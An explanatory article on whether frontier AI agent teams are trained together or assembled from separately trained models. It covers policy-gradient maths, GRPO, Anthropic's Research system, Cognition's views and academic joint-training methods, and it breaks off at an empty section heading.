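# Whether frontier AI agent teams are trained together or assembled from separately trained models

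## What it means to train a team or to assemble one

An agent team is a group of AI agents that work on one task and exchange messages, files or partial results. The agents in current teams run on large language models, which produce text in small units called tokens. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine how probable each next token is, and training means adjusting them. The base model behind K2.5, a system from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, according to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026).

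A developer can get teamwork out of such models in two ways. In an assembled team, written instructions and ordinary software connect models that learned to work alone and never trained on the team's result. In joint training, the agents attempt tasks together, and the developer scores the outcome and uses that score to update the weights behind every role. Other designs lie in between, including some in which only one member of the team learns. Team sizes vary enormously. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes jointly trained teams of up to nine agents and cites a group of around 10,000 that OpenAI ran on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

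The choice matters for safety because training directly optimizes only what its score measures. If models are scored on solo work, their behavior in a team depends on what carries over from working alone. Scoring the team's result does shape that behavior, but only where it affects the result.

### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

The programmer Simon Willison complained in *Building effective agents* that most people who use the word "agent" assume everyone else shares their definition. He praised an article by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, for distinguishing workflows, where predefined patterns tie several models together, from agents, where the models direct their own steps and choose their own tools. A later Anthropic article, which Willison also quotes, defines agents more briefly as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". In this loop, the model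 reads the task and writes a request, for instance to search the web or run a program. Software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's context, which is the text it works from. The model then writes its next request, and so on until it gives a final answer.

The harness is the software around the model, together with the model's standing instructions. It determines what the model sees and what it can do. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model working together. Training adjusts only the model's weights, while people write the harness and can rewrite it at any time. For example, Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how engineers added context resets to the harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit. The article warns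 that such fixes rely on assumptions about what a model cannot do, which become outdated as models improve.

In many teams one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, hands out the parts and combines the results. The agents that receive the parts are its subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well language models do the orchestrator's job, describes subagents that the orchestrator creates during the task. Each gets a role description, a set of tools, its own context and an underlying model, which may differ from one subagent to the next. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* warns that an orchestrator that passes findings from one subagent to another often loses critical details after several handoffs. It also describes a different kind of team, whose members take tasks from a shared queue and work independently for long periods. Parallel-reasoning products are similar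 to these teams in that they run several lines of reasoning at once and then merge them or select among them.

### How a score becomes a change in weights

In reinforcement learning, a model makes a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout, and a grader gives the rollout a numerical score, called the reward. For mathematics, the grader may compare the final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely. In this setting, the model is called a policy because it assigns a probability to each action it could take in each context.

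Write θ for the weights, τ for a rollout and r(τ) for its reward. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, J(θ) = E[r(τ)], which is the average over all the rollouts the model might produce. There is an obvious difficulty. A grader that returns "correct" or "incorrect" has no slope, so nobody can differentiate the grade with respect to the weights. The policy gradient avoids the problem by differentiating the probability of the rollout instead:

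∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ) · ∇ log P(τ) ]

Here P(τ) is the probability that the model, with its present weights, produces the rollout τ, and ∇ is the list of slopes, one for each weight. A rollout's probability is the product of the probabilities of its successive actions and of the tool responses. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. The terms for tool responses have zero slope, because the weights don't affect what a search engine returns for a given query, so only one term per action remains.

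In practice, developers estimate the gradient from a handful of rollouts. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and one succeeds. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25. Subtracting the mean leaves +0.75 for the success and −0.25 for each failure. For every token in every attempt, the training software computes how a small change in each weight would alter that token's probability, then multiplies the result by the attempt's adjusted score. It adds up these products and moves all the weights a small step in the direction of the total. Tokens from the successful attempt become more probable and tokens from the failures become less probable. Moonshot's training objective for K2.5 also uses the difference between an attempt's reward and its group's mean. If every attempt in a group earns the same reward, the differences are all zero and the model learns nothing, so Zarov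 and colleagues, who compare 16 attempts at a time, discard such groups.

This kind of training is gradient-based shaping, which changes behaviour by computing how each weight affects a score and adjusting all the weights accordingly. If a successful rollout contains useless detours, training reinforces them as much as the steps that mattered. The useful steps stand out only over many rollouts, because they appear more often in successes than in failures.

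### Whose weights change, and on whose score

Two questions sort the designs for a team: whose weights change, and whose score changes them?

Teams at one end of the range rely on prompts alone, the written instructions given to each model. Anthropic built a coding team of this kind from a planner, a generator and an evaluator, and reached the arrangement by redesigning the harness. The members of such a team can come from different companies. In one experiment, *SwarmResearch* (2026) paired Claude Sonnet 4.6 as orchestrator with subagents running MiniMax-M2.5. The orchestrator only picked which earlier solution a subagent should build on and could not write instructions. Researchers outside Anthropic have no access to Claude's weights, so they can improve Claude's part in a team only through prompts and software.

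A developer can also train the roles separately. The planner then learns from a score for plans and the worker from a score for finished subtasks, each without the other present. Although this training changes the models' weights, the team is still assembled because no one has scored it as a whole. Most teams are built in roughly this way. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, note that a model trained to answer on its own usually plays the roles in a team, so the agent writing answers never adapts to the agent checking them. *History Matters* (2026) describes the same gap as the motive for one early joint-training method, since independently trained models do not necessarily coordinate well.

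In one-sided training, the team's result provides the score, but training updates only one role. The others are frozen, meaning that they run during training but their weights don't change. Moonshot trained K2.5's orchestrator this way, with frozen earlier versions of the model as subagents. The trained role doesn't have to be the one that hands out work. Zeng and colleagues also describe AggLM, whose main experiments keep the writer of candidate solutions fixed and train only the agent that combines them.

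Joint training scores every role on the team's result. The roles may share one set of weights or each have their own. In Zarov and colleagues' teams, a chief executive and up to eight specialists that it hires all run on the same model. An engineer and an analyst in such a team differ only in their context, which consists of the role description, the task and the work done so far. Other teams share only some of their weights. In *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026), three roles share about 95% of the parameters, and the rest are specific to each role. Zeng and colleagues' separate policies share even more of the model. Each role type has its own small trained add-on, called an adapter, on a common base model that stays frozen. According to *Stronger-MAS* (2025), most language-model teams use a single policy for all agents.

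Whether the models in a team share weights is independent of whether they were trained together. Ten copies of one model, joined by prompts, share every weight, but the team is assembled if that model learned only from solo tasks. Zeng and colleagues built such a team as a comparison for their jointly trained teams by training a model by itself and then putting it in every role. Two models with no weights in common are trained together if training on the team's score updates both.

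A product's outward form does not show whether its agents were trained as a team or assembled from separately trained models. Zhang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, surveyed the public record up to 4 May 2026 and found that Moonshot's system was the clearest published case of a trained orchestrator. The public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, two coding products that run agents in parallel, described how the agents were deployed but not whether they were trained to coordinate.

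### The team objective and its partial derivatives

The differences between these designs can be stated exactly. Let a team have n agents with weights θ1, ..., θn, let τ now be the record of everything the whole team does, and let R(τ) be the team reward, a score for the team's result. The team objective is

J(θ1, ..., θn) = E[ R(τ) ]

*Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) uses a slightly more general form, in which rewards arrive at several points in the task and later ones may count for less. The two forms are equivalent for a team that receives one score at the end.

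The partial derivative ∂J/∂θi is the rate at which the expected team reward changes when agent i's weights move and everyone else's stay put. Mo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Tool-Integrated Policy Optimization*, worked out the policy gradient for a planner that delegates subtasks to workers. The probability of the team's rollout is again a product, so its logarithm splits into a sum over the planner's actions and a sum over the workers' actions. For an agent with its own weights, only the terms for its own actions survive:

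∂J/∂θi = E[ R(τ) · (sum over agent i's actions of ∂ log π(action | context)/∂θi) ]

where π(action | context) is the probability that agent i gives to the action in the context it saw. The agent's own actions supply the direction and the whole team's reward supplies the weight. The designs differ in which of these derivatives anyone computes.

| Design | Weights that change | Derivatives of J computed |
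|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | none | none |
| Roles trained separately | each role's, on its own score Ji | none; training uses ∂Ji/∂θi instead |
| One-sided training | one role's | ∂J/∂θ1 alone, if agent 1 is the one that learns |
| Joint training, shared weights | the single common set | the sum of ∂J/∂θ1, ..., ∂J/∂θn, with all the θi equal |
| Joint training, separate weights | every role's | each ∂J/∂θi, applied to that agent's weights |

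Training roles separately improves the team only to the extent that raising a role's own score also raises the team's. It often does, since a worker that cannot write code is useless to any planner, but the procedure includes no check that the team's score has risen.

One-sided training treats the frozen agents as part of the environment. The Kimi report, for example, describes subagents' outputs as observations from the environment. Like a search result, a subagent's answer affects the reward, but training is not meant to change it. The orchestrator therefore learns to make the best use of its subagents as they are.

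With shared weights, the roles' partial derivatives add up and can conflict. A change that makes the model a better planner may make it a worse worker, and the update follows the net effect. The training software can also favor some roles unintentionally. Zeng and colleagues found that a common way of averaging over tokens gave roles with short outputs, such as judging an answer, more than an equal share of the gradient, while the roles that did the solving learned slowly. Reweighting fixed the slow learning. Shared weights are attractive largely for practical reasons. Mo and colleagues preferred a single model partly because a planner and K separate workers would need K + 1 copies of the system that generates rollouts.

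Agents with separate weights can be trained together without a central trainer that computes every agent's update. In *Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, a paper from well before language-model agents, Peshkin, Kim and colleagues proved that if all agents receive the same payoff and each follows the gradient for its own policy, the updates are identical to those of a single learner adjusting all the policies at once. The agents must learn simultaneously, but they do not need to know what the others chose. The theorem does not provide an efficient way to estimate the gradients. A shared reward is a noisy guide to how much any one agent's actions contributed, and much academic work concerns working out those contributions, a problem called credit assignment.

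### A planner and a worker

An invented example shows how the designs differ. A planner writes a brief for a worker. The brief is short with probability p, and otherwise long and detailed. The worker fills gaps in the brief with probability q, guessing what was intended, and otherwise follows the text literally. The team's chance of success depends on the combination of brief and worker behavior.

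| | Worker fills gaps | Worker reads literally |
|---|---|---|
| Short brief | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Long brief | 0.5 | 0.8 |

A short brief works well with a worker that supplies the missing parts and badly with one that does not. A long brief suits a literal reader, whereas a worker that fills gaps adds things nobody asked for. The team thus has two workable conventions, short briefs with gap-filling and long briefs with literal reading, and the first is better. Weighting each cell by its probability gives

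J(p, q) = 0.8 − 0.5p − 0.3q + 0.9pq

with partial derivatives ∂J/∂p = 0.9q − 0.5 and ∂J/∂q = 0.9p − 0.3. Each agent's best direction depends on the other's habit.

Suppose instead that the two were trained separately. The planner learned to be thorough, so p = 0.1. The worker learned from users who type vague one-line requests, so q = 0.9. Each habit is sensible in isolation, but together they usually pair the long brief with the gap-filling worker, and the team succeeds with probability 0.561. No one computes either derivative, so no gradient update corrects the mismatch. A developer could notice it and rewrite a prompt, which is how assembled teams improve.

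If the developer trains only the planner, the initial gradient is ∂J/∂p = 0.31, because with this worker short briefs succeed 84% of the time and long ones 53%. The planner moves towards short briefs, and at p = 1 the team scores 0.84. If the developer trains only the worker, the initial gradient is ∂J/∂q = −0.21, because with this planner gap-filling succeeds 54% of the time and literal reading 75%. The worker moves towards literal reading, and at q = 0 the team scores 0.75. Either change improves the team, but they lead to opposite conventions. If the developer then trains the other agent as well, the team ends at 0.9 if the planner was trained first and at 0.8 if the worker was.

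Suppose joint gradient ascent adjusts p and q directly and simultaneously, in small steps at the same rate. From p = 0.1 and q = 0.9, the planner shifts towards short briefs while the worker shifts towards literal reading, and q falls to about 0.81. When p passes one third, ∂J/∂q changes sign and the worker shifts back towards filling gaps. The team ends with short briefs and gap-filling, and scores 0.9, which training either agent alone could not achieve.

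Started from p = 0.05 and q = 0.8, the same procedure ends at 0.8. The worker becomes literal before short briefs are common enough to make gap-filling worthwhile, and the planner then does best to return to long briefs. Teams that start with p + q above 8/9 reach the better convention, and those that start below it reach the worse one. Neither agent can gain by leaving the worse convention alone, so joint training optimises the team but need not find its best convention.

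In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone. The equilibrium is strict if every such change lowers the agent's payoff. Peshkin and colleagues proved that gradient training on a shared payoff can settle at any strict equilibrium, even if another equilibrium is much better. They also discuss a game where training can fail in a subtler way. The first agent can take a safe payoff of 5, or enter a branch where the two agents get 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they do not. While the second agent acts fairly randomly, the first does better by taking the 5. But then the agents never reach the branch, so the second agent's choice there never affects the reward, and training does not push it toward an action that would make the branch worth entering.

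The planner and worker example makes joint training look harder than it is in one respect, because it gives the worker a single habit for all briefs, while a language model reads the brief before it acts. If the worker could learn one response to short briefs and another to long ones, joint training would reach 0.9 from both starting points. The trap is a bigger concern for agents that work in parallel and must commit before they see what the others have done.

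## 2025: the first widely used agent teams were assembled

Anthropic's Research feature uses an orchestrator and several subagents to answer a question by searching the web, a user's Google Workspace files and other connected sources. Anthropic published an engineering account of the system on 13 June 2025. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, wrote that the account was by far the most practical he had seen on multi-agent design, and that it had ended his skepticism about agent teams.

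### From a question to a cited report

According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent receives the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan to external memory. The model's context window, the most text it can work from at once, holds 200,000 tokens. Software cuts off anything beyond that, so a long run could lose the plan if it were not saved.

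The lead agent then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, and gives each a part of the question. Each subagent has its own context window. It searches, evaluates the results, identifies what is missing, and adjusts its next query. When it finishes, it returns a condensed set of findings. Together, the subagents can therefore read far more material than one window could hold, while the lead agent reads only their findings.

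The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether the question needs more work. If so, it changes its strategy or creates more subagents. Otherwise, it passes the report and source documents to a separate citation agent, which finds where each citation belongs. The user then receives the finished report.

In the 2025 version, the lead agent waited for a batch of subagents to finish before it did anything else. It could not redirect a subagent midway, the subagents could not coordinate with one another, and one slow search could hold up the entire run. Each subagent's only contact with the rest of the team was a brief at the start and a report at the end.

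### Repairing the team by rewriting its prompts

Early versions went wrong in ways that a single agent could not. Lead agents created 50 subagents for simple questions, and agents distracted each other with constant updates. In another failure, which closely resembles the planner and worker example in the previous section, the lead agent sent briefs as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's chip crisis of 2021, while two others both investigated the supply chains of 2025. The engineers lengthened the briefs by hand, rewriting the lead agent's prompt so that each brief would include an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

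They dealt with the excess of subagents in the same way, by writing rules of thumb into the prompt. A simple factual question gets one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls. A comparison may get two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research may get more than ten subagents. Human testers also noticed that the agents tended to choose content farms (websites that mass-produce articles to rank well in search engines) over academic PDFs and personal blogs. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped fix this.

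Claude did some of the rewriting itself. Anthropic built an agent that tried out a badly described tool dozens of times and then wrote a better description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time.

This is a kind of optimization, done by engineers instead of gradient descent. They ran simulations with the system's real prompts and tools, watched the agents step by step, changed the wording and tried again. About 20 test questions were enough to begin with, because early changes had large effects. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt change that raises the success rate from 30% to 80%. Twenty questions are too few to measure small differences, though, because each one is worth five percentage points. Small changes to the lead agent could also unpredictably alter how the subagents behaved.

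Anthropic called prompt engineering its "primary lever" for improving these behaviors and described no training on the team's result. This is good evidence that Research was an assembled team, though Claude's general training may have included some practice in delegation. If it did, the practice had limited effect, because Anthropic also wrote that language-model agents were "not yet great at coordinating and delegating to other agents in real time".

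### Why the gain was not all teamwork

The team, with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic did not publish the two scores, but if 90.2% is a relative gain and the maximum score is 100%, the single agent scored at most about 53%. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the work and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

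In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) put the ratio of team to single-agent token use at 3.75. In Anthropic's analysis of results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. Anthropic concluded that multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

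The 80% figure describes a statistical association in a different test, so it does not show that tokens produced four fifths of the 90.2% gain. Still, it is a strong reason not to treat the comparison as a measure of teamwork, because extra attempts can help a great deal without any cooperation. Suppose an agent finds the answer to a question 30% of the time. If four such agents work independently, the probability that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. If a judge can recognize the right answer among the four, the success rate more than doubles with about four times the tokens.

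A fairer test would have compared the team with a group of independent agents using the same total number of tokens, with a judge to pick the best answer. Anthropic reported no such comparison. Giving the single agent more tokens would not have been a clean test either, because they might not have fitted into its context window. Anthropic's own argument for the design is that separate windows let a team use tokens that one agent cannot. This benefit is real, but subagents can provide it without learning to work together.

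Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 helped more than giving the older Sonnet 3.7 twice as many tokens. The team itself had a clear advantage in speed, since running subagents and tools in parallel cut the time for complex questions by up to 90%.

### Deep Think, Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's pro models

Google, xAI and OpenAI sold parallel-reasoning products in 2025. These usually run several lines of reasoning on the same problem, whereas Research gives each subagent a different part of the problem.

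Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of its AI Ultra plan at the start of August. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025) describes a model that generates and considers many ideas at once, and revises or combines them before answering. TechTalks' *What to know about Gemini 2.5 Deep Think* (2025) quotes Jack Rae, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, describing parallel chains of thought "that can integrate with each other". On a mathematics problem, one chain might attempt a proof by contradiction while others try Rolle's theorem or Newton's inequalities. Both descriptions suggest that the chains exchange information as they run, though Google did not explain how.

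Google did disclose some relevant training. It had developed "novel reinforcement learning techniques" that encourage the model to use its extended reasoning paths. In a passage that Willison quotes from the model card, its summary of the model's training and testing, Google also wrote that these techniques can use more data on multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving.

Neither statement shows whether Google trained the parallel lines together. Google may have rewarded the merged answer and updated the model on every line that contributed to it, which would be joint training with shared weights. Or it may have trained the model to reason longer in a single line and added the merging afterwards, which would be closer to assembly. The phrase "extended reasoning paths" fits either reading, particularly as it follows a passage about giving the model more time to think. TechTalks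 regretted the lack of detail on the algorithm, which seemed to be the key component of the product. Google has not disclosed how it rewarded the parallel lines, so Deep Think cannot be counted among the products known to be assembled.

xAI released Grok 4 Heavy on 9 July. Its announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), attributes the system's performance to parallel test-time compute, extra computation run in parallel while the model works on an answer, which lets Grok consider several hypotheses at once. The announcement does not explain how the hypotheses are combined. Elsewhere, xAI has described independent agents that work in parallel and finish by "cross-evaluating their outputs" (quoted in Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*). In a livestream, Elon Musk compared the agents to a study group (reported in Built In's *With Grok 4, Elon Musk Promises a Smarter, More Capable AI*). He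 said they work independently and then compare results, and often only one has found the trick, which it shares with the others.

If Musk's description is accurate, some step in Grok 4 Heavy had to recognize a good solution that most of the agents had missed, so the system did not take a simple majority vote. A model can learn to do this through training, or a prompt and its general ability to check a proof may be enough. xAI disclosed that it used reinforcement learning on a cluster of 200,000 graphics processors to improve Grok 4's reasoning and trained the model to use tools. xAI has not said whether any of that training rewarded agents for comparing or sharing their work.

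According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's o3-pro ran multiple instances of a model on the same task. Epoch AI also named GPT-5 Pro and Grok 4 Heavy as products that were more capable and more reliable than their single-instance counterparts. Its account covers how the products ran but not how they were trained. Epoch AI also noted that OpenAI's multi-agent researchers had been involved in the company's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but said it was unclear whether the result was due to multi-agent methods or to easier problems than usual.

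### Cognition's case against agent teams

In June 2025, Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". Yan wrote that running collaborating agents in 2025 "only results in fragile systems", because decisions become too dispersed and the agents cannot share enough context (quoted in Antonelli, *Context Engineering*, 2025).

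Yan explained the reasoning in an interview that September, in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025). Suppose one subagent makes the background for a copy of the game Flappy Bird and another makes the bird. Each has only its own brief, so the background may look like a Mario game while the bird looks like it belongs to a different game. Yan considered it necessary, but not sufficient, to give every subagent everything the main agent has seen and done. Writing code involves many small, unstated decisions, such as what style to use or how one part of the program will call another. Agents working at the same time make these decisions separately, and a record of past work doesn't include the choices other agents are still making.

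Yan therefore preferred to have agents work one after another, each with a full record of the work before it. But that record eventually outgrows the context window. Cognition trained a specialized model to pick out the information worth keeping, which Yan admitted was a considerable investment.

The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's essay suggests. Anthropic itself wrote that teams were a poor fit for tasks in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, and that coding has fewer parts that can be done in parallel than research does. Yan cited Claude Code as a product whose designers carefully restricted subagents to reading, which is also mostly what the subagents in Research do. Much of the dispute therefore depended on whether the agents' actions could conflict. Two research subagents that run the same search waste tokens, but two coding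 agents that make incompatible changes to the same program can break it.

Yan also attributed part of the problem to the models. Engineers who collaborate well keep track of what their colleagues know, don't understand and need to hear, and Yan thought models at the time could not do this reliably. He expected teams to become practical as single agents became more intelligent.

Cognition has since built teams of its own. Cognition's *Devin can now Manage Devins* (March 2026) announced that one Devin could divide a large task among several others, monitor their progress and resolve conflicts between them. Each managed Devin works on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. Ten months after the original essay, Yan wrote on Cognition's blog that "a narrower class" of multi-agent systems now worked, in which extra agents contribute intelligence "while writes stay single-threaded". Roughly,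 other agents may investigate, advise or criticize, but only one agent at a time decides what goes into the code.

ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) summarizes what Cognition had learned, including from an arrangement in which a second agent reviews Devin's code. The reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and about 58% of them are severe. Cognition withholds the coding agent's history from the reviewer, contrary to Yan's earlier advice to share everything, because models tend to make worse decisions as their context grows. A reviewer without that history can also question choices the coding agent made because the user asked for them. The coding agent then filters the reviewer's findings based on what it knows of the user's instructions.

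Cognition had less success with another arrangement, in which a fast, cheap model did most of the work and could consult a stronger one on difficult problems. Its own SWE-1.5 was too weak for the main role, above all in judging when to ask for help and what to ask. Its successor, SWE-1.6, did better but still fell short of what the company wanted. Cognition concluded that this was fundamentally a training problem and said it would train future models with such consultation in mind. Prompts had been enough to stop Anthropic's lead agent from creating 50 subagents, but they could not get a weak model to judge reliably when it needed help.

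Yan said on the Latent Space podcast in 2026, in *The Age of Async Agents*, that multi-agent systems had been "very much not at all possible a year ago". He still found one manager with isolated workers the most practical design. When Cognition let Devins message each other freely, the result was chaotic. He was more hopeful because Devin now sometimes told him he was wrong. Two agents with different information can work out which of them is right only if they don't automatically agree.

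### Noam Brown's doubts about scaffolds

Noam Brown, who led multi-agent research at OpenAI, had a different objection. He doubted that scaffolds, or harnesses, the hand-built steps and roles that developers put around a model, would stay useful. In mid-2025, in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he called them a "crutch" and predicted that many would be "washed away by scale". He pointed to the elaborate systems developers had built before reasoning models existed, which called models such as GPT-4o many times to produce something like reasoning. Reasoning models could then do this when simply given the question, and in many ways the old scaffolding made their results worse.

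Brown thought multi-agent research had the same weakness. Its methods were too heuristic and ignored what AI researchers call the bitter lesson, that general methods which take advantage of more computation eventually beat those built on human insight into a particular problem. He was enthusiastic about agent teams themselves. He argued that human civilization came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and that AIs might achieve far more if they could do something similar. His objection was to heuristic methods, so it applied to Cognition's carefully managed single agent as much as to Anthropic's prompts.

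He also warned against training agents together through the kind of self-play used in Go. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a program that plays against itself converges on a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. That is a sensible target in Go, but Brown said the same kind of self-play would lead to "really weird behavior" in mathematics, because there is no opponent to defend against. Agents that are supposed to cooperate need a different objective.

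Cognition's experience supports part of Brown's prediction. Yan recalled that when Claude Sonnet 3.7 arrived in 2025, much of the work of adapting Devin was removing parts that the better model no longer needed. But Cognition's engineers later built new scaffolding for their agent teams, with managers, reviewers and separate machines. Brown had allowed for this in the short term, telling developers that scaffolds were worth building if they improved a product now, but not worth six months of work. In 2026, OpenAI itself trained agents to work together.

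### What replaced the teams of 2025

Epoch AI had predicted that shift in August 2025. It expected training to make prompts that prescribe roles and numbers of subagents unnecessary, as it had done with "let's think step by step", a phrase that people once added to their questions to make models reason better. It thought that models would learn through training to create and coordinate other instances as a task required, and said that major announcements within a year or two would not be surprising. Moonshot's trained orchestrator appeared within about half a year, and OpenAI's joint training followed by the middle of 2026.

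The forecast that rigid, hand-written frameworks would fade has held up less well so far. Newer models have replaced all those behind the 2025 products, but prompts and software still coordinate many teams, including Cognition's. xAI has followed Grok 4 Heavy with a similar multi-agent product. Cloudflare's *Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent* lists it as a single model in which multiple agents collaborate in parallel on research tasks, with a context window of two million tokens.

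## How academic researchers trained agents together, 2024 to 2026

While companies connected separately trained models with prompts, academic researchers developed ways to train teams of agents on a shared result. Almost all of this work dates from the 18 months beginning in late 2024, according to Zhang's survey. The teams usually had two or three agents, ran on small open models, and mostly worked on tasks that a program could score.

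### Learning each role from the final answer

In *MALT*, Motwani, Smith and colleagues (2024) trained three models to work on a problem in sequence. A generator drafts an answer, a verifier criticizes the draft, and a refiner uses both to write the final answer. All three started as copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had correct final answers to their training questions but no graded drafts or critiques, so they had to infer which drafts and critiques were useful from whether the final answers were correct.

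MALT built a tree of attempts for each question. The generator wrote three drafts, the verifier wrote three critiques of each draft, and the refiner wrote three answers in response to each critique, which made 27 final answers. A final answer scores 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. A critique's score is the average score of the answers that followed it, and a draft's score is the average score of its critiques. Suppose the three critiques of a draft led to three, two and zero correct answers. The critiques then score 1, 0.67 and 0, and the draft scores 0.56. MALT labels everything above 0.5 as good. This draft therefore becomes a good example for the generator, even if its own answer was wrong, because the verifier and refiner could usually repair it.

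Two kinds of training used these labels. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate good examples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. The verifier and refiner went through both, but the generator had only supervised fine-tuning because DPO did not help it. After training, each role had its own weights.

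MALT's main result is a relative improvement of 15.66% on MATH, a set of competition problems. This figure compares a trained team that takes a majority vote over three runs with a single untrained model that answers once. When an untrained team also votes, it scores 53.5%, against 57.25% for the trained team. Without voting, the trained team leads by only half a percentage point on MATH (52.25% against 51.75%) and does slightly worse than the untrained team on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Motwani and colleagues report that the trained models occasionally hallucinate, which voting corrects.

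A further weakness is that untrained models produced the whole tree, so a critique's value reflects how much it helped an untrained refiner. The refiner will have changed by the time the verifier has learned to write such critiques. The tree also grows quickly. A chain of six roles with three responses at each step would need 729 final answers per question.

### Training models in discussion with one another

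In MAPoRL, a method from Park, Han and colleagues (2025), several models learn while working together. They first answer a question independently, then discuss it over several turns. A verifier scores the answers and the discussion, with extra reward for correcting or persuading a partner, and reinforcement learning updates all the models. The updated models then hold new discussions, so each learns from its partners' current behavior.

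Park and colleagues also used a simplified game to show why the partners should learn together. If a model trains with a fixed partner that does not collaborate, its best response may be not to collaborate either. The model gains nothing from listening to an unhelpful partner, so training does not reinforce listening.

*Stronger-MAS* reports that an untrained team with a better division of labor outscored a jointly trained team on GSM8K. Both teams used Phi-3-mini, a model with about 3.4 billion parameters. Joint training with MAPoRL raised the model's score from 65% to 81%, but the untrained team reached 84.4% because one of its agents could use tools to check the other's reasoning.

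MAPoRL adapts proximal policy optimization, an algorithm that needs a critic. A critic is an additional network that predicts how well an attempt will turn out, so that training can reward attempts that do better than expected. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes a centralized critic for a whole team as resource-intensive and unstable at the scale of language models. Most later methods therefore started from an algorithm without a critic.

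### GRPO and the problem of different prompts

Researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) in 2024. For each question, the model makes a group of G attempts, and the training software compares each attempt with the rest of the group. If attempt i earns reward R_i, its advantage is

A_i = (R_i − mean(R_1, ..., R_G)) / std(R_1, ..., R_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In the first section's example of one success in four attempts, dividing by the standard deviation of about 0.43 turns the adjusted scores of +0.75 and −0.25 into +1.73 and −0.58.

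GRPO limits how far one batch of attempts can move the model. Let ρ be an attempt's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the weights that produced it. Training maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip replaces values of ρ outside the range with the nearest limit. If ε is 0.2, making a successful attempt more than 20% more probable brings no further benefit. Many versions also penalize the model for drifting away from a reference model.

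*Dr. MAS* (2026) describes the obvious way to extend this to a team. The team makes several complete attempts at a task, and each attempt receives a single reward. The formula turns these rewards into one advantage per attempt, which applies to every output of every agent in that attempt.

For a single agent, the comparison is fair because every attempt in the group responds to the same prompt. Agents in a team rarely share a prompt. *End-to-End Optimization of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Search Systems via Heterogeneous-Group-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains a search team in which a rewriter turns the question into search queries, a reranker picks out useful results, and an answerer writes the answer. Each role has a different prompt, and even the answerer's prompt varies between attempts, because it contains whatever the other two found. Suppose the answerer does equally good work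 in four attempts but receives good sources in only two, and only those two succeed. The advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training encourages the answerer's words in the attempts with good sources and discourages them in the other two.

According to *Stronger-MAS*, this biases the advantages. If the only reward is the team's, "noise" is a more accurate term than "bias". The other attempts' rewards do not depend on what the answerer writes in this one, so subtracting their average does not change the direction of the expected update. Dividing by the standard deviation distorts the update a little, but this also happens when training single agents. The noise averages out over enough attempts, but real training uses small groups and a limited number of steps, so noise can still seriously harm training.

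*Stronger-MAS* reports that the effect of plain GRPO varied by task. With Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, it lowered a two-agent team's score on CodeContests programming problems from 17.6% to 10.3%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the team scored 30% with plain GRPO and at least 96% with an improved method. But on Plan-Path, which involves finding a route through a grid, plain GRPO raised the team's score from 71% to 96%, and the improved method did no better.

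### Four ways to adapt GRPO to a team

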